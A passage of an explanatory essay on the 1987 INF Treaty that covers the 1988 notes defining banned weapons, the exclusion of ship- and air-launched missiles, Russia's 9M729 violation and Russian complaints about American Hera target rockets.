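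The senators had just had a similar dispute with the Reagan administration over the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defenses against ballistic missiles. The administration claimed that the secret negotiating record allowed it to reinterpret the treaty's limits on testing weapons in space. The New York Review of Books explained that a "broad" reading might allow tests of certain new antimissile weapons there, while a "narrow" reading was stricter. It said the Senate and the administration had spent countless hours on the dispute in the past year.

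In *Reviewing the U.S.-Soviet INF Treaty*, a paper for the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, Ericson (1988) blamed the Senate's rushed 1972 hearings on the ABM Treaty, in which senators paid little or no attention to whether it permitted a future program like the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for missile defenses. He urged senators to question the INF negotiators under oath this time about what they had agreed to and what they believed the Soviets had agreed to.

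Ericson also addressed how to make an answer binding. Experts disagreed about whether the Senate could bind Moscow by merely recording its own understanding of a term. In 1979, during the SALT II debate, a group of Yale professors including Eugene Rostow and Robert Bork had warned that Soviet silence might not count as consent. Ericson advised requiring explicit Soviet agreement to anything that changed or clarified an obligation.

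Sam Nunn, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, took a similar position. According to Time, he invited the Soviet Union to speak out if it disagreed with the administration.

The question then went to the foreign ministers, George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, who discussed it in Geneva on April 14. Shevardnadze sent Shultz a letter the next day, but whatever assurance it gave did not settle the question. The two men discussed it again in Moscow on April 21 and 22, and their governments agreed on a text three weeks later.

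By then, disputes over inspections also threatened the treaty. The Senate postponed its debate on May 9, while some members accused Moscow of backsliding and of leaving loopholes for cheating. Shultz and Shevardnadze met again in Geneva and settled the inspection issues on May 12. The same day, the chief American arms negotiator, Max Kampelman, and his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Karpov, signed a separate document on futuristic weapons, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Schultz, Soviet Agree on Verification*. It was meant to persuade Nunn and other critics that the ban would apply to weapons that did not exist yet.

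### The notes of May 12, 1988

The document consisted of two diplomatic notes. The American note set out a common understanding, and the Soviet reply quoted it in full and accepted it. Five months after the signing, the two governments had written the definition that Glitman had told Quayle they could not write. In the notes, a weapon is "any warhead, mechanism or device" designed to damage or destroy a target. A missile in the range band is a weapon-delivery vehicle if a party has flight-tested or deployed it to carry a weapon or to be used as one, whether the weapon relies on current or future technology.

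The table applies this definition to some ground-launched vehicles with a range of 1,500 kilometers.

| Vehicle | Banned? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile with a high-explosive warhead | Yes | It carries a weapon |
| Cruise missile that has no warhead and destroys its target by hitting it | Yes | The missile itself serves as a weapon |
| Cruise missile with a microwave device that burns out electronics | Yes | The device damages its target, and its novelty is irrelevant |
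| Reconnaissance vehicle of a type that has never carried a weapon | No | The notes exclude vehicles that do not deliver weapons |
| Vehicle that jams radar | Probably not | Jamming interrupts a radar without damaging it |
| Ballistic missile developed and tested solely to intercept other missiles in flight | No | The notes preserve the exception in Article VII(3) |

The definition could still have caused disputes over the jammer, because it depends on what a device is designed to do. The same transmitter might blind a radar for ten minutes at low power and ruin it at high power, so the two governments could have disagreed about whether it was a jammer or a weapon.

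The notes also seem narrower than Article VII(1), because they define a weapon-delivery vehicle as a *ground-launched* missile, while the article seems to apply to a missile tested from any platform. A government that had tested a missile with a warhead only at sea could have cited the notes to argue that a land-based version carrying a camera was legal. These loopholes were small compared with the one the senators had found, which might have let both sides replace the missiles they were destroying.

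The Senate's resolution of ratification also required the president to obtain Soviet agreement that the notes had the same force as the treaty, and the two governments confirmed this in Moscow at the end of May. The State Department's letter about missiles with one long test flight never had that legal weight.

### The missiles both militaries later wanted

The ban on conventional missiles made compliance much easier to judge. When the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with the 9M729, the charge, as the Congressional Research Service quotes it, concerned the range of a ground-launched cruise missile. American officials did not have to show that the missile carried, or would ever carry, a nuclear warhead. Under a nuclear-only treaty, Russia could have admitted the range and claimed that the missile was conventional, which would have been very hard to disprove. In the treaty's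 31 years, none of its main disputes was about whether a warhead was nuclear.

The two militaries gave up more under the ban on conventional missiles as conventional weapons improved. Aviation Week (1987) reported the week after the signing that defense analysts expected a shift from nuclear weapons to advanced conventional ones and a faster arms race in exotic technologies. The treaty, especially after the May notes, barred the resulting weapons from ground-launched missiles in the banned range, so the two militaries had to put them on other platforms or do without.

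In the 2000s, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld explored putting conventional warheads on some of the nuclear ballistic missiles carried by American submarines, so that the United States could strike terrorist groups far from its bases at short notice. Russia Matters, a website on Russia and its relations with the United States, calls this a workaround and gives the lack of medium-range ground-based missiles, which the treaty had banned, as one of the reasons for it. The plan would have recreated at sea the confusion that the treaty had removed on land, because a Russian officer who saw such a missile launched could not have known whether its warhead was nuclear or conventional.

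After the treaty ended, the United States and Russia both turned to missiles of the kind it had banned. The US Army's Typhon launchers fire conventional Tomahawks, and the Oreshnik that Russia fired at Dnipro carried no nuclear warhead, although it can carry one. A treaty limited to nuclear missiles might have allowed both governments to have these weapons, but each would have had to trust the other's word about which warheads they carried.

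## Ground launch: why missiles on ships and aircraft stayed legal

The INF Treaty did not ban missiles on ships, submarines or aircraft. Soviet negotiators tried from 1981 to 1985 to include aircraft and naval missiles in the agreement, but American negotiators resisted.

### What each side proposed

In 1981 the Soviet Union proposed that it and NATO each keep no more than 300 "medium-range" missiles and aircraft in Europe and the waters around it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Soviet approach would have covered American sea-launched cruise missiles and some of the American aircraft in Europe that could carry either nuclear or conventional bombs. British and French weapons would have counted toward NATO's limit, and by the Soviet count the two countries had 162 missiles, more than half of the 300 allowed.

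The American zero option of the same year covered only missiles on land. Under it, the Soviet Union would destroy missiles already in service, and the United States would give up deploying missiles that had not yet arrived in Europe. It placed no limits on American ships and aircraft. Soviet negotiators had some reason to call this lopsided, though their own proposal was lopsided too.

The two sides came closest to a real discussion about aircraft in 1985. On July 9 the Soviet delegation listed the aircraft it wanted to limit: three Soviet bombers (the Backfire, Badger and Blinder), seven American types, the French Mirage IV and the British Tornado. Three of the American types flew from aircraft carriers, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objected that these mainly had conventional missions. The United States was willing to discuss equal limits on some land-based aircraft, but only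 at a level that would not weaken NATO's conventional forces.

On September 30, 1985, the Soviet side included a ban on cruise missiles with ranges over 600 kilometers in a broader nuclear arms proposal. The agency's summary mentions no launch platform, so the ban would presumably have covered Tomahawks on ships and cruise missiles on bombers as well as those on trucks. It would have closed most of the gap the final treaty left open.

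Two weeks later, the Soviet position on aircraft changed. In an informal offer on October 14, Soviet negotiators mentioned aircraft only in passing, as something for a later stage, and they left aircraft out of their approach after that. When Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik a year later, the Soviet side did not bring up American aircraft in Europe.

The agency, which was writing for senators and had little sympathy for Soviet arguments, does not explain the change. But the October 14 offer suggests a reason, because it would have removed every Pershing II from Europe while letting the United States keep 100 to 120 ground-launched cruise missiles there for a time. Soviet leaders had probably decided that they wanted to be rid of the Pershing II more than any other American weapon, and that arguing about fighter-bombers would not help.

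### What the United States wanted to keep

NATO planned to use its aircraft against a larger Soviet army. The same F-16 could carry conventional or nuclear bombs, so limiting it as a nuclear weapon would also have weakened NATO's conventional defenses. The United States gave up ground-launched conventional cruise missiles in 1987, but giving up the aircraft would have been a much greater loss because they already existed and its allies depended on them.

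The Navy valued its sea-launched Tomahawk for both nuclear and conventional attacks. Verification gave the administration another reason to leave it out of the treaty. American negotiators argued in 1987 that a complete ban on intermediate-range missiles would be simpler to monitor than a treaty that let each side keep some of them. A single missile on a truck was enough to prove a violation of a complete ban, so inspectors did not have to count missiles as they would under a limit.

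Counting would have been especially hard on ships. Under a limit of 200 nuclear cruise missiles at sea, for example, inspectors of a hypothetical fleet of 30 destroyers with 60 launch tubes each would have had 1,800 tubes to check. Some would have held anti-aircraft missiles, some conventional Tomahawks and some nuclear ones, and the count could have changed whenever a ship reloaded. Submarines would have been even harder to inspect, since they are safe only as long as nobody knows where they are.

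The administration also had reservations about inspections. It had proposed letting inspectors visit suspect sites, but it reconsidered after the Soviet Union accepted a complete ban in July 1987, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same right to enter sensitive American facilities and private property. Given these concerns, it was unlikely to allow inspections of its submarines.

Verification only partly explains the exclusion. The difficulty of checking warheads explains why the two governments did not agree on a limit. But they could have banned long-range cruise missiles at sea altogether, both nuclear and conventional, which would have spared inspectors most of the counting. They did not do so because the US Navy wanted to keep the missiles.

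### The same missile on land and at sea

The Tomahawk shows the effect most clearly. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* gives the official count of its ground-launched version, the BGM-109G, as of November 1, 1987. The United States had 309 deployed in Europe (119 in Britain, 108 in Italy, 62 in West Germany and 20 in Belgium) and another 133 in reserve, mostly at home. The missile had a range of about 2,500 kilometers. Over the next three and a half years, American crews cut up the airframes and crushed or flattened what was left.

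The naval Tomahawk was nearly the same missile as the ground-launched BGM-109G, and the Navy's nuclear version had about the same range. In January 1991, before the last BGM-109Gs had been destroyed, American ships began firing conventional Tomahawks at Iraq. They fired nearly 300 in that war.

Soviet negotiators anticipated part of this problem. When Gorbachev accepted a complete ban in July 1987, they demanded that neither side convert its banned missiles into other weapons, for example by turning ground-launched cruise missiles into sea-launched ones. The United States agreed within a week. The Navy therefore could not take over the Air Force's 442 missiles, but it could still buy as many new Tomahawks as Congress funded.

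The Soviet Union also had to destroy its RK-55 cruise missiles, which Richter counts at 84, but it kept the SS-N-21, a very similar missile for submarines.

| Missile on land | What happened to it | Closest counterpart at sea | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGM-109G (United States) | The US destroyed all 442 by mid-1991 | Tomahawk | It stayed in service on ships and submarines |
| RK-55 (Soviet Union) | The Soviet Union destroyed all 84 before they entered service | SS-N-21 | It stayed in service on submarines |
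| 9M729 (Russia) | Russia deployed it on trucks in 2016, and the US called it a violation | Kalibr | Russia deployed it on ships and fired it at Syria |

The treaty allowed missiles on ships even when the ships were on an inland sea. On October 7, 2015, four Russian warships in the Caspian Sea fired 26 Kalibr cruise missiles at targets in Syria, more than 1,500 kilometers away. Three of the ships were corvettes of less than 1,000 tons, small enough to travel between Russia's seas by river and canal. The Caspian has no natural outlet to the ocean, so for military purposes the missiles came from deep inside Eurasia. Firing the same missiles from trucks on the shore would have broken the treaty.

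### A loophole or a bargain

One view is that excluding missiles on ships and aircraft only moved the threat. Henry Kissinger's 1988 testimony that submarine missiles and aircraft could do the job of the SS-20 suggests this. So does the Soviet Union's decision to send missile submarines to patrol closer to the American coast after the first American missiles arrived in 1983. A naval Tomahawk also fits the definition of a loophole.

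The other judgment is that the two governments knowingly left ships and aircraft out so they could get rid of the weapons that worried them most. In 1985 American negotiators defended their focus on missiles by saying missiles were the main threat. *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021) records that the Soviet Union and Western peace movements put the Pershing II's flight time at 5 to 8 minutes, while NATO's experts calculated 15 to 20. Even the longer time would barely have been enough to wake the general secretary and explain the situation.

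These judgments are compatible, because a government can deliberately leave a loophole to get a deal. A better way to assess them is to check how well each one fits the weapons.

The argument about a crisis fits the Pershing II and the SS-20 fairly well. A submarine near the coast could strike about as fast, but the separate talks on strategic arms already covered its ballistic missiles. The argument does not fit cruise missiles, because they were much slower. At 800 kilometers an hour, a BGM-109G would have taken two and a half hours to fly 2,000 kilometers, as would a Tomahawk launched from a ship. Soviet negotiators seem to have seen the difference, since in September 1986 they again proposed an interim deal that would have let the United States keep some cruise missiles in Europe but no Pershing IIs.

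The main difference between the BGM-109G and the naval Tomahawk was political. NATO wanted missiles on European soil because they would tie the United States to Europe's defense in a way that a submarine in the Atlantic did not. Their presence there also drew protesters, who camped for years outside the British base at Greenham Common. These were good reasons for Moscow to want the land-based missiles gone, but they had little to do with how dangerous a cruise missile was in a crisis.

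The INF Treaty left the United States free to build up a large force of nuclear cruise missiles at sea, but the country chose not to. Its choice does not support the claim that the threat simply moved. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered the Navy to take its nuclear Tomahawks off its ships and submarines, and the Navy later retired them. The order was part of the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, parallel pledges by Washington and Moscow that, according to Gassert and colleagues, did away with most of their short-range nuclear weapons.

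The threat from conventional missiles did move to sea. Tomahawks on ships became a standard American weapon, and the Congressional Research Service lists them among the precision weapons that Russian planners wanted to be able to deter. The United States also returned to the sea for nuclear missiles after accusing Russia of violating the treaty. Christopher Ford, who ran arms control policy on the National Security Council staff in 2017, describes this decision in *The INF Treaty's Two Ghosts* (Ford, 2025), a speech to former treaty officials. He recalls that the Pentagon used its 2018 nuclear policy review to announce a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, which it called "an INF-Treaty compliant response" to the Russian violation. American planners could get a nuclear missile of intermediate range without breaking the treaty by basing it on submarines.

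Ships were still not a perfect substitute for land. By late 2015 Russia had shown that it could hit distant targets with cruise missiles launched from small ships. In December 2016 it deployed a similar missile on trucks, even though this put the treaty at risk. Defense Secretary James Mattis said that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage", but the Russian government evidently thought the missile was worth the risk. A truck costs much less than a warship, can hide in a forest and does not need a port. The US Army bought its own ground launchers, called Typhon, after the treaty had ended, which suggests that the United States also saw advantages in launching from land.

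Aircraft have taken on more of the role of ground-launched missiles than ships have. In The Insider's *With neighbors like these*, the missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann expects Russia to build far fewer ground-launched intermediate-range missiles than air-launched weapons such as the Kh-101 cruise missile, even though no treaty now bans the ground-launched ones. The INF Treaty would have allowed the Kh-101 because it is launched from aircraft.

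Excluding missiles on ships and aircraft looks like a reasonable bargain for ballistic missiles and a loophole for cruise missiles. The ban on the Pershing II and the SS-20 removed weapons whose mix of speed, accuracy and location had no close equivalent elsewhere in the two arsenals. The ban on the BGM-109G removed only one way of launching a cruise missile that stayed in production. Both countries also kept engineers, factories and designs that they could later use for a ground-launched version.

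### Testing naval missiles on land

Engineers often prefer to test a new naval missile on land before they put it on a ship. It is cheaper, they can surround the launcher with instruments, and a failure does not endanger a crew. But under the treaty, a missile fired from land could count as ground-launched. Article II, in the text published by the Reagan Library, defined a launcher to include "a fixed launcher" as well as a mobile one, so using a fixed test stand did not remove that risk.

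Article VII(11) solved this with an exception. According to the State Department's analysis, which the White House sent to the Senate, both sides needed the exception to test submarine-launched ballistic missiles and sea-launched cruise missiles on land. It also applied to air-launched missiles. The exception covered only missiles that their owner did not intend for ground-based use. The owner had to fire them at a test site, from a fixed launcher that was used only for tests and looked different from the launchers of ground-launched missiles.

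Satellite photographs could help to check most of this, since they can show where a launcher stands, whether it has wheels and what it looks like, but they could not show whether the owner meant to keep the missile off trucks. Paragraph 11 did not require the owner to announce a test or name the naval missile involved, although the treaty did require advance notice for test flights of booster systems. If a cruise missile flew 2,000 kilometers from a concrete stand, the other side could not tell whether it had seen a lawful naval missile or the first test of a banned one.

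A government that wanted a banned missile could exploit this by flying the missile 2,000 kilometers from a fixed stand, as if it were meant for ships, and then 450 kilometers from a truck, as if it were a short-range missile for the army. Each flight would look lawful by itself, but the second would be illegal because a short test did not lower a cruise missile's legal range. To prove the violation, the other side would have to show that both flights used the same type of missile.

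### The 9M729

This is essentially what the United States accused Russia of doing. Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained the charge at a press briefing in late November 2018. His office published his opening statement as *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, and The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) called it the most detailed American description of the violation up to that point.

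Coats said that Russia had probably begun to develop the 9M729 in secret by the mid-2000s and had completed a full program of flight tests by 2015. Russia first flew the missile "well over" 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometers from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests gave Russia an intermediate-range missile that it could fire from a truck. Coats thought that Russia had planned the tests this way to hide what it was doing.

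If this account is right, paragraph 11 did not exempt the long flights, because it covered only missiles that the owner did not mean to use on land. If Russia intended from the beginning to launch the 9M729 from trucks, the first long flight was already a violation, but nobody outside the program could have known that at the time.

Rose Gottemoeller, then under secretary of state, gave Congress much the same explanation in late 2015. She said the United States knew by 2008 that Russia was testing a cruise missile, but it could well have been a missile for ships or aircraft, which the treaty permitted. American officials learned only later in the test series that it was ground-launched. They briefed Congress in late 2011, raised the matter with Russia in May 2013 and announced the violation in July 2014.

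Some Republicans suspected that the Obama administration had held the news back until the Senate approved New START, the administration's treaty on strategic weapons, in 2010. Ford, who worked for the Senate and then for the Trump administration, reports this suspicion, but people who had analyzed the tests told him that the evidence had taken a long time to collect and check. The exception makes their explanation more believable, because for several years each flight could be interpreted as legal.

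Outside experts had even less information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* (2014) first pointed to the R-500, a different cruise missile, and took the American announcement as a sign that the case did not involve a naval missile tested on land. Three months later, the Russian press reported that a cruise missile had flown 2,600 kilometers in 2013. A Defense Ministry source said it was a naval missile that Russia had fired from a platform on land to save money and make data easier to collect.

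The Congressional Research Service found the naval explanation unconvincing, partly because American officials kept referring to a ground-launched missile. Coats's account suggests that the explanation was half right, since the long flights came from the kind of launcher a naval test would use, but the missile was meant for the army. It is not publicly known whether the 2013 flight was one of those flights. The 9M729 may also be descended from a naval missile. Russia Matters cites a February 2017 *New York Times* report that Russia had converted the naval Kalibr for launch from land.

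### Russia's answer

For years Russian officials denied that the missile existed. On November 29, 2017, Ford made its Russian designation, 9M729, public in a speech in Washington. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, then acknowledged that the missile existed but denied that its range was illegal. A year later he described it as an upgrade of a missile from the Iskander-M, a truck-mounted system. He said that Russia had fired it to its maximum range at the Kapustin Yar test site on September 18, 2017, and that it had flown less than 480 kilometers.

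This was a weak defense, because one flight did not determine a cruise missile's range under the treaty. The date was also odd, because according to Coats, Russia had finished its test program in 2015, two years before the flight Ryabkov cited.

Russian officials do not appear to have publicly used paragraph 11 as a defense. To do so, they would have had to admit the long flights and argue that a missile the army already had on its trucks was not for use on land.

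On January 23, 2019, the Russian military showed foreign military attachés and reporters the canister of a 9M729. The missile was slightly longer than the 9M728 (also called the R-500), a related missile that was legal. Russian officers said the extra length held a larger warhead and a new guidance system. American and NATO officials stayed away. Andrea Thompson, an American under secretary of state, had already said that an inspection would not let the United States "confirm the distance that missile can travel."

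### An estimate from the outside

Hoffmann has since tried to calculate the range from public information. He started with Russia's statement that the 9M729 was 53 centimeters longer than the 9M728. The 9M728 seems to be about 6.2 meters long, the same as the export version of the Kalibr, which makes the 9M729 at least 6.73 meters long. A drawing that the Russian state outlet Sputnik published in 2019 gives the same length and a diameter of 51.3 centimeters.

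From these dimensions he estimated how much fuel would fit. After he had allowed for the folded wings, the engine's air inlet and the missile's structure, he was left with about 433 liters, or 407 kilograms of a dense missile fuel. He assumed that the 9M729 uses the Kalibr's engine, which burns about 314 kilograms an hour at full thrust and 188 at the 60 percent that it probably needs to cruise at 800 kilometers an hour. That is enough fuel for about 2.16 hours:

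407 kg ÷ 188 kg per hour × 800 km per hour ≈ 1,730 km

Several of these figures are guesses, and the drawing may not have come from an official source. But the result holds even with large errors. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Approximate range |
|---|---|
| Hoffmann's figures | 1,730 km |
| Ordinary jet fuel instead of the dense kind | 1,470 km |
| Full thrust for the whole flight, with no gain in speed | 1,040 km |
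| Half as much fuel | 860 km |

The missile would have to carry less than about 118 kilograms of fuel to keep its range below 500 kilometers at the cruising speed and fuel consumption Hoffmann uses. That is well under a third of what he thinks would fit. Russian officers showed a missile with a very small tank at their presentation in 2019. Hoffmann finds this hard to believe, and he is probably right, because an army has little reason to build a missile almost seven meters long and leave so much of its fuel space unused. His estimate supports the American charge without relying on secret evidence about the tests.

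The same method suggests that the shorter 9M728 was also illegal. If the 9M729's extra 53 centimeters held only fuel, the 9M728 would carry about 100 kilograms less fuel and could still fly roughly 1,300 kilometers. Yet the United States never accused Russia of violating the treaty with the 9M728. Either Hoffmann's method overstates the range of both missiles, or the 9M728 was illegal and the United States let it pass.

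Hoffmann leans toward the second explanation, that the 9M728 caused no dispute because Russia never flew it farther than 500 kilometers. The treaty's definition did not require a long flight, but an American official accusing Russia needed evidence that other governments would accept. Evidence of a long flight was much easier to defend than an estimate of fuel tank size.

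## Target missiles: rockets that fly like banned missiles

For about twenty years, Russian officials complained that the United States was breaking the treaty with the target rockets it openly launched for missile defense tests. These rockets flew much like the missiles both countries had scrapped. A State Department fact sheet from December 2017, reproduced in DefenseMirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017), dates the first complaint to about 1999. The two governments broadly agreed on what the rockets were made of but disagreed about whether Article VII(12), the exception for booster systems, allowed the launches.

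### Why a test needs a realistic target

An interceptor has to find an incoming warhead, distinguish it from the debris around it and hit it within a few minutes. Engineers can model much of this on a computer, but eventually they have to fire at something that moves like a warhead and looks like one to radars and heat sensors. In the 1990s the United States was developing several such defenses, including THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense). In *Hera*, Clem and Warren, two engineers at the company that built the main American target, write that the missiles these defenses were meant to stop had ranges of 70 to 3,000 kilometers.

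The faster a ballistic missile is moving when its engines stop, the farther it can fly. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the earth, the farthest it can coast is v² ÷ g, where v is that speed and g is the acceleration of gravity. A missile moving at 1.5 kilometers per second can coast about 230 kilometers, and one moving at 3 kilometers per second can coast about 920. So an army that wants to practice against a warhead arriving at 3 kilometers per second will normally need a rocket that can fly about 1,000 kilometers, and the treaty banned ground-launched missiles of that range.

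Gennady Khromov, who took part in the INF negotiations, acknowledged in armscontrol.ru's *The Use of "Hera" Missile Violates the INF Treaty* (2000) that intermediate-range missiles made the best targets for this kind of defense, but that neither country was allowed to have them. He thought the Pentagon could have used missiles with ranges under 500 kilometers, boosters launched from aircraft, or modeling instead, and supposed that it had found all of these too complicated and expensive.

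### Hera and a later target

Khromov objected to the Hera target missile. Its two stages were the upper stages of the Minuteman II, a retired American intercontinental missile. Clem and Warren give it a range of 75 to 1,140 kilometers and a speed of 1.5 to 3 kilometers per second. Crews launched it from a fixed stand, and the company could also supply a single-stage version.

Much of Hera's guidance came from the banned Pershing II. Warren, Strasser and colleagues report in *RST-1* that Hera reused about 90 percent of the Pershing II's airborne computer code. This was awkward but apparently legal, because the October 1987 compromise let each side remove a missile's guidance parts before destroying it. One planned version, a maneuvering target, was also to use the Pershing II's reentry vehicle, the part that carries the warhead back through the atmosphere.

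RST-1 was a Hera flight on October 9, 1996, at the White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. It tested how well THAAD's radar could cope with confusing objects. The rocket's parts tumbled at different rates after they separated, and two canisters released a hundred Mylar balloons to imitate the debris of a burst fuel tank.

The target climbed to about 310 kilometers but did not go far. According to the flight plan, its engines would stop 26.5 kilometers from the launch pad, when it was moving at 1,902 meters per second and climbing at 83.2 degrees, almost straight up. Its horizontal speed was therefore only about 225 meters per second. Over roughly 460 seconds of coasting, that comes to another 104 kilometers:

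26.5 km + (0.225 km per second × 460 seconds) ≈ 130 km

Hera could also follow what its engineers called a "Pile Driver" trajectory, in which the second stage pushed the target downward. The target covered only 75 to 160 kilometers but arrived fast and at a shallow angle, like a missile at the end of a much longer flight.

L3Harris (2025) describes a later American target, also with two stages, that is used to test THAAD and the Navy's Aegis defenses. The company calls it medium-range, which in American usage means 1,000 to 3,000 kilometers. A cargo aircraft drops it in flight, so it would not have counted as ground-launched even if the treaty had still been in force. Khromov had listed air launch as one of the alternatives. Its motors are a new design, which could have been a problem under Article VII(12) if the United States had launched the target from land.

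### What Article VII(12) required

In the analysis that the White House sent to the Senate with the treaty in January 1988, the State Department called the exception in paragraph 12 essential for continuing research on reentry vehicles and "defensive systems." It also pointed out that, even without the exception, the treaty did not cover rockets that were not weapon-delivery vehicles.

That second argument would not have been enough for Hera, because under the type rule a single flight with a dummy warhead could defeat it. Six of Hera's first seven flights carried water in the reentry vehicle, and on RST-1 the water substituted for a chemical warhead simulant. American lawyers could reply that nobody had flown Hera "for weapon delivery", but paragraph 12 gave them a stronger argument.

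The paragraph allowed only "existing types of booster stages", which kept either side from developing new rocket stages under the label of research. It gave no cutoff date for "existing", but the State Department later took the date to be June 1, 1988, when the treaty took effect. Hera's stages were much older, although engineers had modified the first one and given it a new tail section. The treaty also left open whether a modified stage was still the same type.

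The stages also had to differ from those of the missiles named in Article III. Hera met this condition because its stages came from the Minuteman II, which the treaty did not cover. Hera's Pershing II guidance did not violate the condition, which applied only to stages.

The treaty also limited parties to using the boosters for research and development, "to test objects other than the booster systems themselves." Most of the later argument was about these words.

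Each side could have no more than 35 launchers for such boosters. FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* (1987), which contains the data that the two governments exchanged at the signing, lists 30 American launchers at eleven sites and 5 Soviet launchers at two. The negotiators evidently chose a limit that the United States already met. They did not limit the number of boosters, so a party could have stored several hundred for its 35 launchers.

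Finally, the launchers had to be fixed, above ground, and at research sites specified in the memorandum. This did more than the numerical limit to keep the boosters from becoming a useful weapon, because an enemy would have known from the memorandum where to aim at every launcher. The SS-20's launchers were road-mobile, so an enemy could not have known this about them.

The research sites were exempt from inspection. Instead, Article IX(6) required each party to announce the date and place of a booster launch at least ten days ahead. The State Department explained that this would help the other side's satellites and sensors observe the launch, so that nobody could secretly test a banned missile by calling it a booster. The notice did not have to describe the stages or the payload, and Russia had no right to look inside a Hera's nose.

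### The Russian complaint

Russian diplomats raised Hera in the Special Verification Commission, where American officials were at first "puzzled", according to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*. The complaint soon became public. RFE/RL's *Moscow Says U.S. Rocket Test Violates 1987 Accord* (2001) quotes Lieutenant General Vyacheslav Romanov of the Russian general staff as saying that Hera was exactly the kind of missile the treaty had banned. He recalled that Moscow had scrapped the Oka, which had a similar range, because the Americans insisted. But the Oka was on the treaty's list, so the comparison is a weak legal argument and mainly reflects the army's lasting anger over the Oka.

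Russia's main premise was that Hera had the characteristics of a banned missile. Russian sources accurately described it to SpaceDaily as a land-based missile with a range of more than 1,000 kilometers, made from Minuteman stages and Pershing II guidance, and said that Article VI therefore prohibited its production and testing.

The argument had a legal gap, because only Hera's longest test flight determined its range under the treaty. RST-1 covered about 130 kilometers. The first seven Hera flights all followed either the same type of trajectory or the Pile Driver, so they probably all landed within 200 kilometers of the pad. On that record, Hera's range under the treaty was far below the 500-kilometer minimum, even though it could have flown more than 1,000 kilometers.

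The State Department did not use this argument in its 2017 reply, perhaps because the argument would have failed once a Hera flew 500 kilometers. Hera's builders had longer flights in mind. They listed Kwajalein, in the Pacific, as one of the places where it could serve. The coordinates in the 1987 memorandum put the American launch site on Wake Island about 1,100 kilometers from the one at Kwajalein. A Hera fired from one site toward the other would have needed the exception.

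Russia's complaint also assumed that the launches gave the United States practice with banned missiles. The Russian Foreign Ministry, in a statement relayed by APA, said that the United States had used such targets for more than two decades, and it linked the tests to improving elements of weapon systems. The premise has some merit, because Hera's engineers kept Pershing II software working for years after the last Pershing II was gone, and Hera's crews learned to assemble, move and launch a two-stage missile of about the same range class. Both would have helped a government that wanted to build a new missile of this kind. But paragraph 12 permitted launches of rockets with these ranges, and the people who carry out any such launch learn something about missiles.

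The last premise was that someone could convert Hera into a weapon by replacing the water in its nose with a warhead. This might not have been very hard mechanically, but the treaty had no rule against rockets that a party could convert into weapons. If the United States had deployed even one Hera with a warhead, the exception would no longer have protected that missile, and the type rule would have applied to the others.

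Khromov also argued from the wording that "objects" in paragraph 12 meant payloads that a booster carried into the upper atmosphere or space. In a missile defense test, he said, the military was testing its defenses against a missile, not testing a payload. He was right about the target, because on Hera's intercept flights the second stage stayed attached to the reentry vehicle, and the interceptor was aimed at a large part of the missile itself.

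### The American reply

The State Department answered in 2017 by going through the conditions of paragraph 12 and stating that the United States had met them all. It added that the launches were meant to develop missile defenses, not the target missiles themselves, and that the United States had given Russia notifications and documents.

This reply fits the text better than Khromov's reading. His quotation from the clause stops at "objects" and omits "other than the booster systems themselves", the clause's only limit on those objects. The clause does not require the booster to carry the object under test, and an interceptor is an object other than the booster. The department's reference to "defensive systems" in January 1988 also shows that the American government understood the exception this way more than a decade before the dispute. Khromov could have replied that the same passage refers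 to "the payload that is tested", and that an explanation written for the Senate did not bind Moscow, but his reading would still have depended on a restriction that the clause does not state.

The reply is weaker for some of Hera's own flights. Clem and Warren list the objective of each of the first seven.

| Flights | Listed objective | What the flight mainly tested |
|---|---|---|
| April 1994, October 1995, February 1996 | Demonstration | Hera |
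| March 1996, July 1996, early 1997 | Intercept | The THAAD interceptor |
| October 1996 | Radar tracking | The THAAD radar |

A demonstration flight shows that a new target works, which is hard to distinguish from testing the booster system. The State Department itself wrote in its fact sheet that the condition meant a missile "must not be used to test its own booster system." American lawyers could have replied that each demonstration also tested a reentry vehicle and its instruments, but the treaty allowed the boosters to be used *only* to test other objects. The better defense was that these flights were too short for the ban to apply, even without the exception.

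The United States' choice of launch site for its targets also raised a question. In a decision published in the Federal Register (1995), the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization, the Pentagon agency in charge of the tests, chose to fire targets into White Sands from Fort Wingate, an army depot elsewhere in New Mexico, because it needed longer flights than White Sands alone could accommodate. Unlike White Sands, Fort Wingate is not on the 1987 list of research launch sites.

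The treaty required both sides to update their data every six months, and the United States could have declared a new site that way. But in the text published by the Reagan Library, Article VIII refers to bases specified in the memorandum "or in subsequent updates", while paragraph 12 refers only to the memorandum. A strict reader could have concluded that no research sites could be added after 1987. The State Department's fact sheet refers more loosely to "declared" sites. Khromov did not raise this, although it would have been a more precise complaint than his argument about payloads.

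Thomas Moore, who handled arms control for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee until 2013, defended the tests on other grounds in Arms Control Wonk's *Russia Claims U.S. INF Violations* (2014). He was replying to a statement the Russian Foreign Ministry issued after the United States announced its finding about the Russian cruise missile. Moore thought the ministry had made its charges public only because of the American finding. He may have been right about the ministry, but Romanov had publicly made the same accusation thirteen years earlier.

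Moore relied partly on Article VII(3), the exception for interceptors. That exception covered the missile that THAAD fired, but it did not cover Hera, the target missile that Russia had complained about. Moore did not cite paragraph 12, the provision that the American government relied on.

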